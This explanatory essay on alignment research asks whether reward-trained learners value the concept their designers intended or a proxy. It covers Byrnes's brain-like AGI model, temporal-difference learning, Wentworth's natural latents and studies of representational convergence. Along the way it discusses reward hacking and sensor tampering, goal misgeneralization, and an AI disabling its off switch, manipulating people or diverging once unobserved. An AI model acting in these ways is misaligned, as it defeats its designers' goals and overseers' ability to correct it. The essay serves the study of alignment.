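# Do learners tend to value the natural concept people intended, or a simpler proxy?

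## The question, and how a reward teaches a learner to value something

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by scoring what happens to it. The designer writes a fixed rule, the reward function, that turns events into a number, and a learning algorithm then changes the machine so that high numbers become more frequent. This rule usually stands in for a goal the designer has in mind. What the machine ends up valuing depends on what it learned to connect with the reward, which may be the designer's goal or something that accompanied it in training. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with giving AI systems the motivations their designers intended, disagree about which to expect when no one takes special steps to influence the result.

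In Alex Turner's *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), an agent receives a reward when it goes near a diamond. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the much harder question of what people value and what future they want. Suppose the agent has just walked up to a diamond on a table and received the reward. Its concept of a diamond is active at that moment, and so are its concepts of a shiny object, of being close to something, of the reading on the sensor that detects the diamond, and of the supervisor across the room, who looks pleased. The reward could lead the agent to value any of these, and as long as they all occur together, the agent's behaviour will not show which ones it values.

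In this example, "diamond" is the intended concept, the one the designer wanted the agent to value. A proxy is a different concept that accompanied reward in training but doesn't always match the intended one in other situations. An agent that values shiny things will do well in the training room but may later collect mirrors. One that values closeness may sit beside a single diamond and never look for a second. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which the system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a proxy. The sensor reading and the supervisor's approval are part of what can be called the reward process, which is everything that produces the reward, including sensors, code and human raters with their mistakes. If an agent holds a piece of glass up to a badly made sensor, it scores well on the reward function in a way its designer did not want, which is usually called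 specification gaming or reward hacking.

### Two parts of a learner

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, has tried to work out how a reward shapes what a learner wants, starting with the brain. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem consists mainly of the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and makes up over nine-tenths of the human brain by his estimate. It produces little of use at birth and acquires nearly all its content from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is a set of evolved rules. It runs the reflexes an animal needs from the first day and sends the signals that train the learning subsystem. According to an essay on the theory in the magazine Asterisk, squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn social deception because different innate signals train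 them, although the learning parts of their brains have much the same structure.

The reward function is part of the steering subsystem. In an animal, it makes pain bad and eating when hungry good. In a machine, programmers would supply it, and Byrnes, in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), describes it as a slot in the source code where they can put any code they like.

The learning side has two distinct parts. One is the world model, which predicts what will happen next and improves by comparing its predictions with later sensory input. It builds up concepts this way, first for simple patterns and then for patterns among those patterns, until it has something that corresponds to grass, debt, or a diamond. But these concepts and predictions don't give the learner a reason to choose one action over another. Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from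 DeepMind, which would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero.

The value function supplies the preference by estimating how good the world model's current content is, whether that is a perception, a memory or a plan. If a plan's estimate is high, the plan persists and controls behaviour; otherwise another plan replaces it. Byrnes thinks the brain has hundreds or thousands of similar predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors, each tied to a different signal from the steering subsystem, such as goosebumps or tears. Of these, the value function matters most for what a learner pursues over longer periods.

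A learner needs a value function as well as a reward function partly because rewards arrive late and a planner needs an estimate in advance. The more important reason here is that the steering subsystem has no access to the concepts in the world model. *Asterisk* describes a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. The feeling depends on innate circuits, but those circuits contain no representation of a colleague or of science, and the genome could not have specified in advance which neurons would come to hold one. A programmer who writes a reward function before training has the same problem. The network does not yet contain a concept of "diamond", so the code has to refer to something measurable, such as a sensor's output or the press of a button. The connection between reward and the concept has to form during learning, and it can form wrongly.

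It is not settled how well this picture fits real brains. *Asterisk* calls its details far from validated but points to some findings in its favour. Fei Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is where one would look for a large stock of species-specific rules. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron that send signals to different compartments of a learning centre, so at least one animal clearly has many parallel training signals. But Byrnes expects most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, to reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, because they believe evolution built specialised modules into it.

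The dispute matters when someone uses people or animals as evidence about machines. It matters less for the diamond agent, because engineers can build a system with a reward function, a world model and a value function however the brain works. But not every AI system is built this way. Byrnes says today's large language models are different because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text rather than from reward.

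### How the value function learns to predict reward

The standard method is temporal-difference learning. A later estimate is usually based on more information than an earlier one, so the learner can use it to correct the earlier estimate without waiting for the final outcome. At each step, the algorithm compares the value function's previous estimate with the sum of any reward that has since arrived and the new estimate. It then raises or lowers the previous estimate to bring it closer to that sum.

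In an invented example, an agent walks down a corridor, enters a room and reaches a diamond, where it receives a reward of 10. Its estimates of future reward start at 0, and each correction closes half the gap. On the first run, the corridor's estimate doesn't change because the room's estimate is also 0. The reward then raises the room's estimate to 5. On the second run, the corridor's estimate rises to 2.5 because the room's estimate is now 5, and the reward raises the room's estimate to 7.5. After many runs, both estimates are close to 10, the agent predicts the reward almost exactly, and learning nearly stops.

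Something very similar happens in monkeys. *What is intelligence*, an excerpt in The Transmitter, describes experiments from Wolfram Schultz's group in which a visual cue came before a treat. Once the monkeys had learned the connection, the cue caused extra dopamine release and the treat no longer did. If the experimenters then withheld the treat, the dopamine neurons' firing fell below its background rate. Peter Dayan and Read Montague recognised this pattern as the error signal of temporal-difference learning. It is good evidence that brains train something on errors in predicted reward, but it does not show which of a mind's many concepts are corrected.

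The corridor and room were a simplification. The value function works on the contents of the world model, so value attaches to concepts or combinations of concepts. Byrnes gives an example in *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning* (revised 2024). A person downstairs feels cold, thinks of a cosy sweater, and spends thirty seconds climbing the stairs to fetch it. During the climb, the innate circuits have no evidence that anything good is happening, so they use the value function's guess. Once the sweater is on, warmth and touch provide a real signal, which overrides and corrects the guess. What the person sees changes constantly on the way, but the idea of putting on the sweater stays active throughout. The idea can therefore gain value from the pleasure in one step, without learning having to work backwards through the climb a fraction of a second at a time.

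Byrnes differs from the textbooks on one detail. In the textbooks, the value function learns to predict the sum of all future rewards, but he suspects the brain predicts something closer to the next one. For example, a stubbed toe that hurts for forty seconds doesn't seem twice as bad afterwards as one that hurts for twenty. The two versions give the same value when the only reward comes at the end, as in a game of Go or one walk to the diamond.

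Neither version refers to what the designer wanted. Training corrects errors in predicting reward, so it won't correct a value function that predicts the rewards received so far. In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), the tenth post of his series, Byrnes stresses how many such functions there are. A learner punished for lying may come to dislike lying, or to dislike getting caught. A value function that favours the arrival of reward itself fits every possible history. The predictions of these functions differ only when the learner considers something new, which a capable planner does all the time. The diamond agent might think of growing stones in a laboratory, or of rewriting the sensor's software. Its value function hasn't been trained on either idea, and can only match parts of the new thought to parts of old ones.

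### What "by default" means

Here, "by default" means through ordinary training, with no special effort to rule out proxies. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) uses the phrase in nearly this sense. Wentworth asks whether AI systems would turn out aligned anyway if deep learning kept improving with more data and computing power, and researchers kept whatever architectures worked. Turner's agent does not quite fit this definition, because his plan includes a stage in which the trainers replace the diamond with other objects and penalise the agent for approaching them.

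Ordinary practice blurs the line somewhat. Developers who see an agent chasing glass beads will change the reward function or the environment and train again. Byrnes describes this loop as the normal way to get such systems working, so it would be artificial to exclude it. But the loop only deals with proxies that are already visible in the agent's behaviour, and it only works if developers notice them and can still make the change.

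### Four questions in one

Whether the agent comes to value diamonds depends on several things that writers on the subject often conflate. First, it has to form the intended concept. Credit assignment, the step in learning that determines which active concepts gain value when reward arrives, can only add value to concepts in the agent's world model, which contains almost nothing early in training. An agent that has never learned to tell diamond from glass cannot value diamonds as such. So one question is whether learners tend to form the concepts that people have in mind.

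Even if a learner forms the intended concept, reward may attach to a neighbouring concept instead. Byrnes expects advanced systems to understand their designers' intentions perfectly well, but denies that this understanding will make the systems adopt them. He borrows a thought experiment from the writer Scott Alexander, in which aliens arrive, prove that they created humanity, and explain that they meant us to eat our children. We would understand them and refuse. Likewise, an agent could have an excellent concept of diamonds and know that its makers care about them, yet value shininess instead.

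An early mistake of this kind need not last. If the agent later finds that shiny glass beads bring no reward and dull, uncut diamonds do, "shiny" will predict reward poorly, and the agent should come to value it less and "diamond" more. This correction requires the agent to encounter things that fit one concept but not the other while its values can still change. Whether varied experience reliably corrects such mistakes is a third question, and much of the optimists' case depends on it.

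Suppose the reward itself is flawed because the sensor also responds to certain fakes. "Diamond" then predicts the reward slightly worse than "whatever sets off the sensor", so further experience, which helped against shininess, now favours the latter. Byrnes points out that a value function that predicted reward with complete accuracy would give a very high estimate to a plan for tampering with the reward signal, so the designer does not want complete accuracy. The designer wants the learner to discard the proxies and then stop at the intended concept, but nothing in the training rule identifies that point.

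Wentworth and Turner are on the hopeful side. Wentworth is known for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different learners form the same useful summaries of the world. Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, in which past rewards build up learned influences on decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect training to leave a system valuing a jumble of things that correlated with reward. In reply to Turner's plan, Soares wrote that the agent would probably acquire goals about glittering things and about being close to diamonds. Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares on several points and thinks severe problems arise by default. But few of these people give the same answer to all four questions. Byrnes has little doubt that a capable learner will grasp what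 its designers meant. Wentworth thinks other learners will probably share the concepts people care about, yet put the chance of alignment by default at only about 10 per cent. Turner believes that simple techniques can achieve a lot, but his open questions include how to ensure that the diamond concept forms and that the agent's motivation forms around it.

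## Whether different learners form the same concepts

Reward can teach an agent to value diamonds only if the agent's world model contains the concept "diamond" or something close to it. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is the most developed argument that it will contain such a concept. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims that could be true or false independently.

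One claim is that the physical world abstracts well. For most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much less than a full description of it. A gear consists of a huge number of moving atoms, but anyone predicting the rest of the gearbox needs only the gear's angle of rotation. Wentworth explains this mainly by noise and chaos. If balls bounce elastically in a box, any small uncertainty about their positions grows until the original positions no longer help predict anything, whereas the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. A far more intelligent observer would face nearly the same limit, because intelligence can't make up for imprecise knowledge of the starting conditions.

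Wentworth also claims that these small summaries are the concepts people use every day, such as trees and cars, and that a wide variety of learners will come to use roughly the same ones. Neither follows from the first claim, because even if the world abstracts well, people's words could reflect local needs, or machines could learn good summaries that nobody had thought of.

In 2021, Wentworth planned to test this by simulation. He wanted to model physical systems in detail, calculate which information is relevant at a distance, check whether people recognise the results as familiar objects, and train various learners on the same systems to see which summaries they learn. Brute-force calculation would take far too much computing power, so the project turned to theory to look for shortcuts. Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed the work in *Natural Abstractions* (2023), almost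 two years after Wentworth announced the project, and found it worrying that there had still been no major experiment.

### The mathematics of natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make the theory more exact in *Natural Latents*. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about what they observe but may explain it with different hidden variables, which statisticians call latents. A coin's bias, for example, is a latent because people see only the flips. They ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

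Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents observe, and let Λ be a latent. It is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The mediation condition is

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

In words, X₁ gives no further help in predicting X₂ to someone who already knows Λ. The redundancy condition is

H(Λ | X₁) ≈ 0 and H(Λ | X₂) ≈ 0,

where H(Λ | X₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains for someone who has seen only X₁. Either part is therefore enough to work out Λ. Mediation prevents a latent from leaving out anything that connects the two parts, and redundancy prevents it from including details that only one of them reveals. The temperature of water at equilibrium meets both conditions. As *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* points out, a thermometer gives the same information in any part of the bucket.

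To check the conditions in a simple case, suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times. Let X₁ be the first 500 flips, X₂ the last 500, and Λ the coin's probability of landing heads. An observer who doesn't know Λ can learn about one half from the other, because 350 heads in the first half make about 350 likely in the second. But an observer who already knows that Λ is 0.7 learns nothing about the second half from the first, so mediation holds exactly.

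Redundancy holds only approximately. The share of heads in 500 flips estimates the bias Λ with a standard error of √(Λ(1 − Λ)/500), which is largest for a fair coin, at about 0.02. Two people who each saw a different half of the flips would usually give estimates within a few hundredths of each other. They wouldn't agree to the tenth decimal place, so the halves share only a rounded version of the bias.

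If X₁ and X₂ were single flips instead of halves of 500 flips each, mediation would still hold, but neither flip would give much evidence about the bias, and the pair would have no useful natural latent. The exact number of heads in all 1,000 flips fails both conditions, even though it looks more informative than the bias. Neither half reveals the total, and the halves aren't independent given the total. If the total is 700 and the first half has 360 heads, the second must have exactly 340.

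Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error for a related case, with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. They ask whether most flips in the first batch were heads, a yes-or-no question with at most one bit of uncertainty. Someone who saw only the second batch would have 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. Most of this comes from coins with a bias close to one half, for which the two batches often have different majorities.

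Their central theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. For the exact case, suppose Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy. Redundancy means that one can calculate Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Mediation means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the two calculated values are also independent given Λ. Since the two values are always equal, they must be constant given Λ, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

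So if Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that satisfies mediation. If both are natural, each is a function of the other, so they carry the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse: only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. This is because Bob could use all of X₁ or all of X₂ as his latent, since either satisfies mediation, and Alice's latent would have to be recoverable from each one alone. Small errors in the conditions lead only to small errors in the result. For the two batches of flips, the theorem's upper bound on the error is about 0.12 bits.

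### What the theorems leave open

These results rest on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob must agree on what X₁ and X₂ are and make the same predictions about them, and Bob's latent must account for everything that connects the two variables. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent.

No one has proved that a learner will form a natural latent where one exists. Chan, Lang and Jenner noted in 2023 that there was no theorem showing that training or evolution selects for shared concepts, and the 2025 paper gives only informal reasons to expect learners to form natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so it suits a system that can pass only a little information from one stage to the next. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, which suits a system that must work when some of its inputs are missing. These pressures are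 plausible, but a network with spare capacity could easily keep other information too.

Learners may not easily agree on X₁ and X₂, because the same system can be described with different variables. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of two particles whose positions are always either both positive or both negative. If we describe the system by the two positions, the sign is redundant information, because we can learn it from either one. If we describe it by the centre of mass and the distance between the particles, that redundancy disappears. Physicists use both descriptions, and the theory doesn't predict which one a learner will use.

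The theorems also apply to the information a learner stores, regardless of its form. An encrypted file contains the same information as the original, but a reader who can't decrypt it can't use that information. Chan, Lang and Jenner make this point with a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. The form matters for the diamond agent because credit assignment works on concepts the agent can use. If the agent can work out "diamond" only by a long calculation from other things it represents, the concept may not be active when the reward arrives.

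One of the review's objections was that earlier theorems in this line of work described an infinite limit, whereas most familiar concepts matter only over limited distances. For example, a gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away but not to someone in another galaxy. This objection is now weaker, because the 2025 theorems apply to finite sets of observations and allow for error, so they have at least some bearing on concepts like a gear's rotation.

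Another difficulty with using this theory as a reason for optimism about values is that proxies can be natural latents too. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which can be worked out from any small patch of a photograph. The shininess of a stone is similarly redundant, since any facet reveals it. A world model made up entirely of natural latents could well contain both "shiny" and "diamond", and the mathematics doesn't favour either as the thing to value.

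### Are the shared concepts separate from one another?

Reward can pick out a concept from examples much more easily if there are few candidates. Chan, Lang and Jenner identify this as a distinct part of the hypothesis, which they call discreteness, and note that no theorem supports it. For example, a gear's temperature and speed of rotation can both be recovered from any small piece of it, but so can any weighted sum of the two. If learners could just as well adopt any of these sums, the possible concepts would form a continuous range, and two learners would have no reason to settle on the same one. The review also mentions Charlie Steiner's worry that there may be too many very similar natural abstractions for the idea to be useful in alignment.

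Wentworth defends the claim that concepts are discrete in the discussion below *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. People can learn what someone else means by a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the word could refer to any possible grouping of physical states. People who have never left a tropical island have no concept of snow, but Wentworth doesn't expect two people who have one to have intuitive concepts that differ by an arbitrarily small amount. Learning words from so few examples is good evidence that people start with a short list of candidate meanings. It is weaker evidence about machines, since people have similar brains and bodies and usually share much of a culture.

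Even with all that in common, people sometimes form concepts that others find hard to grasp. One participant in the same discussion describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position relative to the stars. Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes didn't exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above, though both systems work well enough for crossing the same sea.

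Another participant distinguishes the claim that good abstractions exist from the claim that there is only one natural set of them. The success of science supports the first claim. Alignment without special effort would be much easier if the second were true. Otherwise, a learner could be very good at predicting diamonds while using a concept that differs from ours.

### Evidence from neural networks

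Much of the experimental evidence comes from research unconnected to Wentworth's theory. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. Lists from two networks can't be compared directly, so for each input, Huh and colleagues found the other inputs with the most similar lists in each network and measured how much the two sets overlapped.

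They first did this for 78 vision models with various designs, training methods and data. Models that could handle many visual tasks resembled one another closely, while the weaker ones varied more. They then gave pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models, and compared the neighbours again. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, even though most of the language models had been trained only on text and most of the vision models only on images. Huh and colleagues suggest that every additional task rules out some ways of representing the data, so fewer remain that work for a general-purpose model, and that larger models are more likely to find the best one.

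A more modest explanation could account for at least part of this. People chose what to photograph and what to write about, so both kinds of model learned from those choices. The cause may not matter much for a system trained on human data, but it weakens the case that an agent trained from scratch in a simulated world would arrive at the same concepts.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two reasons larger networks can seem more alike when they aren't. Wider networks use more numbers for each input, which alone raises some measures of similarity, even for unrelated data. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a chance match is more likely. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pictures and captions, recalculated the best match each time,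 and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. It reduced the correlation between the language models' capability and centred kernel alignment, a standard measure of overall similarity, from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched the vision models more closely on which inputs were near each other, but not on how near they were. The same pattern appeared when language models were compared with video models. Gröger and colleagues therefore argue for a weaker hypothesis, that networks converge on local neighbourhoods.

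It remains open whether the networks share more than that. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) showed that the correction can remove a trend when researchers apply it to the best match over all layers, because the match expected by chance varies with the properties of each model. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, it changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend with model size kept its direction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but finds no consensus about what the models converge on, and notes that the link between performance and similarity appears only in the neighbour measure.

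Even the neighbour measure depends on how fine the comparison is. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues found in 2026 that the overlap collapses on larger test sets if the number of neighbours stays the same, and concluded that the models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the comparison becoming finer, because an input's ten nearest neighbours among a million pictures are much more like it than its ten nearest among a thousand. In several of their tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

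*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You et al., 2026) tried to separate the relations between inputs from the distances between them. One measure was the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects all the inputs. The trees from different models overlapped, which also suggested shared structure. But when Shi and colleagues examined pairs of vision and language models, about 88 per cent of the links shared by the two trees joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so the overlap is mostly the earlier finding in another form. The safest reading of all these studies is that capable networks tend to represent the same things as similar, at a fairly coarse level.

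### Comparisons with people

The diamond agent's designer needs machines' concepts to match people's, as well as each other's. Huh and colleagues cite several studies in which networks' internal activity resembled brain activity, and one in which networks matched people's perception of visual similarity even though their training had no obvious connection to it. They also cite evidence that the match with brains depends a good deal on the training data.

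*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes how brain recordings could be used to test whether brains and machines approach the same representation. If they do, larger models, models trained on more tasks, and models that handle images as well as text should each match the recordings better. This pattern would show that progress in AI brings models closer to brains, but not how close they end up.

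Chan, Lang and Jenner's review mentions AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which may be a better example for the optimists. AlphaZero learned concepts that human chess players use, and it can't have copied them because it trained by playing against itself and saw no human games. But chess gives every player the same pieces, rules and goal, which leaves less room for different concepts than the physical world does. The review also lists evidence against a strong form of convergence. In one study, networks with the same design, trained on the same data in the same order, learned different representations for a task in abstract algebra.

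A 2011 experiment by Shinkareva and colleagues, described by a participant in the online discussion, tested whether concepts are similar across people. A program learned to tell tools from dwellings using the brain activity of all but one of the volunteers as they read the words. It then had to classify drawings from the brain activity of the person left out, and it did so reliably for 8 of 12 people. This suggests that people's concepts are arranged similarly, but tools and dwellings are so different that the result may not extend to finer distinctions.

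### The same arrangement with different boundaries

A concept such as "diamond" has to include some things and exclude others. The similarity studies compare how networks arrange their inputs, but they don't show where each network would set a concept's boundary. For example, two learners might rate five stones by how much they differ from a mined diamond. Both might put the mined diamond at 0, a laboratory-grown diamond at 1, moissanite at 3, cubic zirconia at 4 and glass at 7. Every measure of similarity would then give them a perfect score. But one may count everything up to 2 as a diamond and the other everything up to 5, so the second learner, if it valued diamonds, would be satisfied with cubic zirconia.

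Philosophers call a version of this the disjunction problem. If a mental state occurs around both diamonds and good imitations, it might represent diamonds and sometimes be mistaken, or it might correctly represent "diamond or good imitation". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies the problem to neural networks. It argues that similar internal structure isn't enough to establish what a representation is about, and that stronger evidence may have to come from how a system uses the representation in tasks.

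Tests on ordinary examples will often miss such differences. Two people who each see 500 flips of a coin will disagree about half the time on whether heads are in the majority if the coin is fair, but almost never if its bias is 0.6. Averaged over all coins, they agree very often, because most of their disagreements are about coins that are close to fair. Likewise, few captioned pictures from Wikipedia would distinguish a diamond from moissanite. The study by Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours for each, so the neighbours make up about one per cent of the set, and a diamond's neighbours might include any picture of a clear, sparkling stone.

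Such differences occur in practice. Chan, Lang and Jenner cite a study in which separate training runs of BERT, a language model from Google, generalised differently to other tasks.

The optimists reasonably answer that the boundaries often already exist in the world. No series of natural materials leads gradually from diamond to glass, so two learners can draw the line anywhere in the gap and still classify every stone they meet in the same way. Wentworth adds in the online discussion that concepts can survive surprising discoveries about the underlying structure of things. When people first saw through a microscope that wood is made of cells, they learned a new fact about trees and went on calling the same things trees. Similarly, a learner whose concept of diamond refers to whatever its examples have in common could discover the carbon lattice and then reject imitations that had fooled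 it before.

But this works only as long as the gaps stay empty. People have already made stones that fall between diamond and glass, and an agent that can manufacture things could make many more. It would have a motive to do so if some material that was easy to make just barely counted as diamond under its own concept.

### Having a concept without valuing it

Even if an agent's concepts exactly matched people's, that wouldn't determine its values. A butcher and a vegetarian can have the same concept of meat and agree about every borderline case. Similarly, an agent can form a precise and useful concept of "diamond" by learning to predict the world, without valuing diamonds. Chan, Lang and Jenner count Byrnes among the critics who think that work on natural abstractions doesn't address the most important obstacles to alignment. Wentworth's case for alignment by default also requires training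 to make use of the concept once the system has it.

Sharing concepts with people still helps, because researchers who look inside the system can more easily recognise a concept that resembles their own. But a better world model gives the agent a clearer idea of what counts as shiny, what pleases the supervisor and how the sensor works, as well as of what a diamond is.

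## Whether the concepts people intend are among the shared ones

Trees and diamonds are favourable examples for the optimists because the boundaries of these concepts mostly exist in the world already. But few people want a powerful AI mainly to value diamonds. They want it to be helpful, promote human flourishing, and avoid manipulating the people it talks to. No instrument measures these things, and people who use the words often disagree about particular cases, so a learner might share our concepts of stones and trees and still lack the concepts its designers need most.

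### How alien an AI's concepts could be

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth's best guess was that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky about the danger from AI comes from a single difference in belief, which is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. In 2022, Yudkowsky described AI as "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and built from different concepts than people use.

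Wentworth then worked out what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. In the extreme case, human concepts have no faithful translation into the AI's own terms, so the AI couldn't follow instructions as people mean them. If it cared about keeping humans around, it would care about its own version of "human", and might replace us with something that fitted that version but took fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99 per cent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at 10 to 20 per cent. In the more realistic form of the worry, a translation exists but is very long, so designers would need great precision to give the AI the goal they meant.

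Some readers doubted that a capable AI could lack human concepts. Wentworth offered the example of an AI that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. No computer could do this, but it gives a worst case to reason about. Because people are made of quantum fields too, such an AI could predict everything they say and do without using concepts like "person" or "company". One reader replied that the AI could surely switch to human concepts when it needed them, just as physicists who know relativity can still solve school mechanics problems. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, answered that nothing would push it to switch. To pass an exam, it could predict which marks on the paper would lead the grader to award points, and ignore what the questions mean.

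Another participant said this would become dangerous once no human overseer is present. While an overseer is there, the AI can predict a real person's reactions, and its mistakes show. After that, its judgment of whether a person would accept something depends entirely on its learned stand-in for a person, which matched real people during training but could differ from them almost anywhere else.

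The example shows that great predictive skill doesn't logically require human concepts. It is weaker evidence about real learners, which have limited computing power and need summaries that take little computation to use. A summary that makes human behaviour easy to predict will probably include something like "person". Another comment added that an AI with thoroughly foreign concepts couldn't learn from human science books either, and would have to repeat centuries of experiments. An AI that can understand human discoveries can probably also understand what people want.

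### Concepts that depend on the thinker

Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his 2022 statement. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because any predictor has to deal with electrons. He expects an AI's concepts to differ more from ours when they are about what one can do with things, and much more when they are what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's internals.

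Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". People find something easy when it takes them little effort, but the effort is in the person, not the thing. An AI may have nothing like effort. It might sort problems by which kinds of method work on them and have no general concept of easiness. Yudkowsky admits, though, that this concept may be general enough to have a counterpart in an AI. He considers both human values and corrigibility (roughly, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down) heavily reflective. He says most people overlook how such concepts depend on the mind using them, because they project the boundary onto the world.

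Participants found it hard to say exactly which concepts are reflective. One classed "appealing" as reflective, and "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as not. Another objected that marriage does depend on the thinker. After a Catholic annulment and a legal divorce, a priest may say that the couple were never married, while other people say they were. Human values look reflective because so many of them concern people's own experiences, such as happiness and pain, and control over their futures. If a robot's only goal were to reduce the amount of blue in the universe, that goal would be much less reflective.

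But a reflective concept can become an ordinary one if we say whose internals it refers to. For example, "easy to understand" depends on who is thinking, so we can specify "easy for humans to understand", which is a fact about humans that a different kind of mind can study like any other. One commenter expected to be able to learn what an alien species values and finds easy without resembling it.

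Wentworth made a similar point when he answered Yudkowsky a year and a half later. He agreed that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" as people do, but he thought, without being confident, that the human version might be a natural concept for any mind that models humans. If so, designers could use the concept, as long as they didn't assume that an AI that has it also cares about it. He also said he would first use a powerful AI for science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts.

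Wentworth had also come to suspect that corrigibility isn't reflective. Yudkowsky describes it by imagining an AI that knows it is prone to errors, builds a second AI, and asks how it would want the second one to behave. This description is very reflective, but the behaviour it describes need not be, and there may be a more direct way to describe it. Nobody has yet given a direct description that both sides accept, so this possibility doesn't yet answer Yudkowsky.

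### Predicting people means modelling what they value

A commenter on the exchange gave a more general reason to expect an AI's concepts to include human values. Predicting events that depend heavily on people requires predicting the people, and the most efficient way to do that is often to treat them as pursuing goals. An efficient model of such events should therefore represent those goals fairly explicitly. The commenter was less sure about the values people would hold after more thought, but expected an AI to represent these too, just as someone who watches a young cousin grow up can often guess what the cousin will care about as an adult.

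A critic replied that people's actions often contradict the values they profess. The commenter answered that a good predictor would represent both, because people use their professed values to understand themselves, which affects what they do. Even knowing what someone is trying and failing to express would help, just as a teacher who knows the right answer can better predict students' mistakes. The critic accepted that an AI could understand all this, but doubted that either kind of value is coherent enough to guide it in circumstances far from ordinary life.

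If the commenter is right, the AI's world model includes the concept "what humans value" because, like "diamond", it helps with prediction. The commenter saw little reason for the AI's own values to resemble this concept by default, but thought researchers might be able to use it as a goal.

Neither Yudkowsky nor Wentworth expects a learner to reliably come to value the intended concept by default. Yudkowsky doubts that machine learning can reliably direct an AI at any goal its builders choose, even if the AI has a suitable concept, and he guessed that this doubt accounted for most of his disagreement with Wentworth. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do this either. He hopes other methods will work, such as finding the part of an AI that searches for plans and giving it a new target. They do disagree about whether researchers with better tools would find the intended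 concept inside the AI.

### Manipulation and free will

Byrnes doubts that some of these concepts can serve as targets. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), he argues that people find manipulation and empowerment easy to think about only because they have a mistaken picture of free will. He could not find a usable True Name, Wentworth's term for a definition exact enough to remain correct when a powerful AI pursues it in unfamiliar conditions.

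In the mistaken picture, each person contains a self whose choices have no earlier causes. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the event back to Bob's will and say that Bob manipulated Ahmed. By the same reasoning, an AI empowers people if they get what they want of their own free will. A corrigible AI leaves decisions to its supervisor's free will, so it must not disable the off switch or talk the supervisor out of using it.

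But Ahmed's choices and deepest desires do have earlier causes, in his biology and surroundings. An AI that understood those causes well could predict how each remark would change what he wants. Byrnes compares such an AI to a person balancing a pile of rocks, who has no notion of letting the rocks decide for themselves. As the AI's understanding of people improved, the line between advice and manipulation would become less clear to it. People already blur this line in their own favour, since they tend to call it inspiration or leadership when they become skilled at changing what others want.

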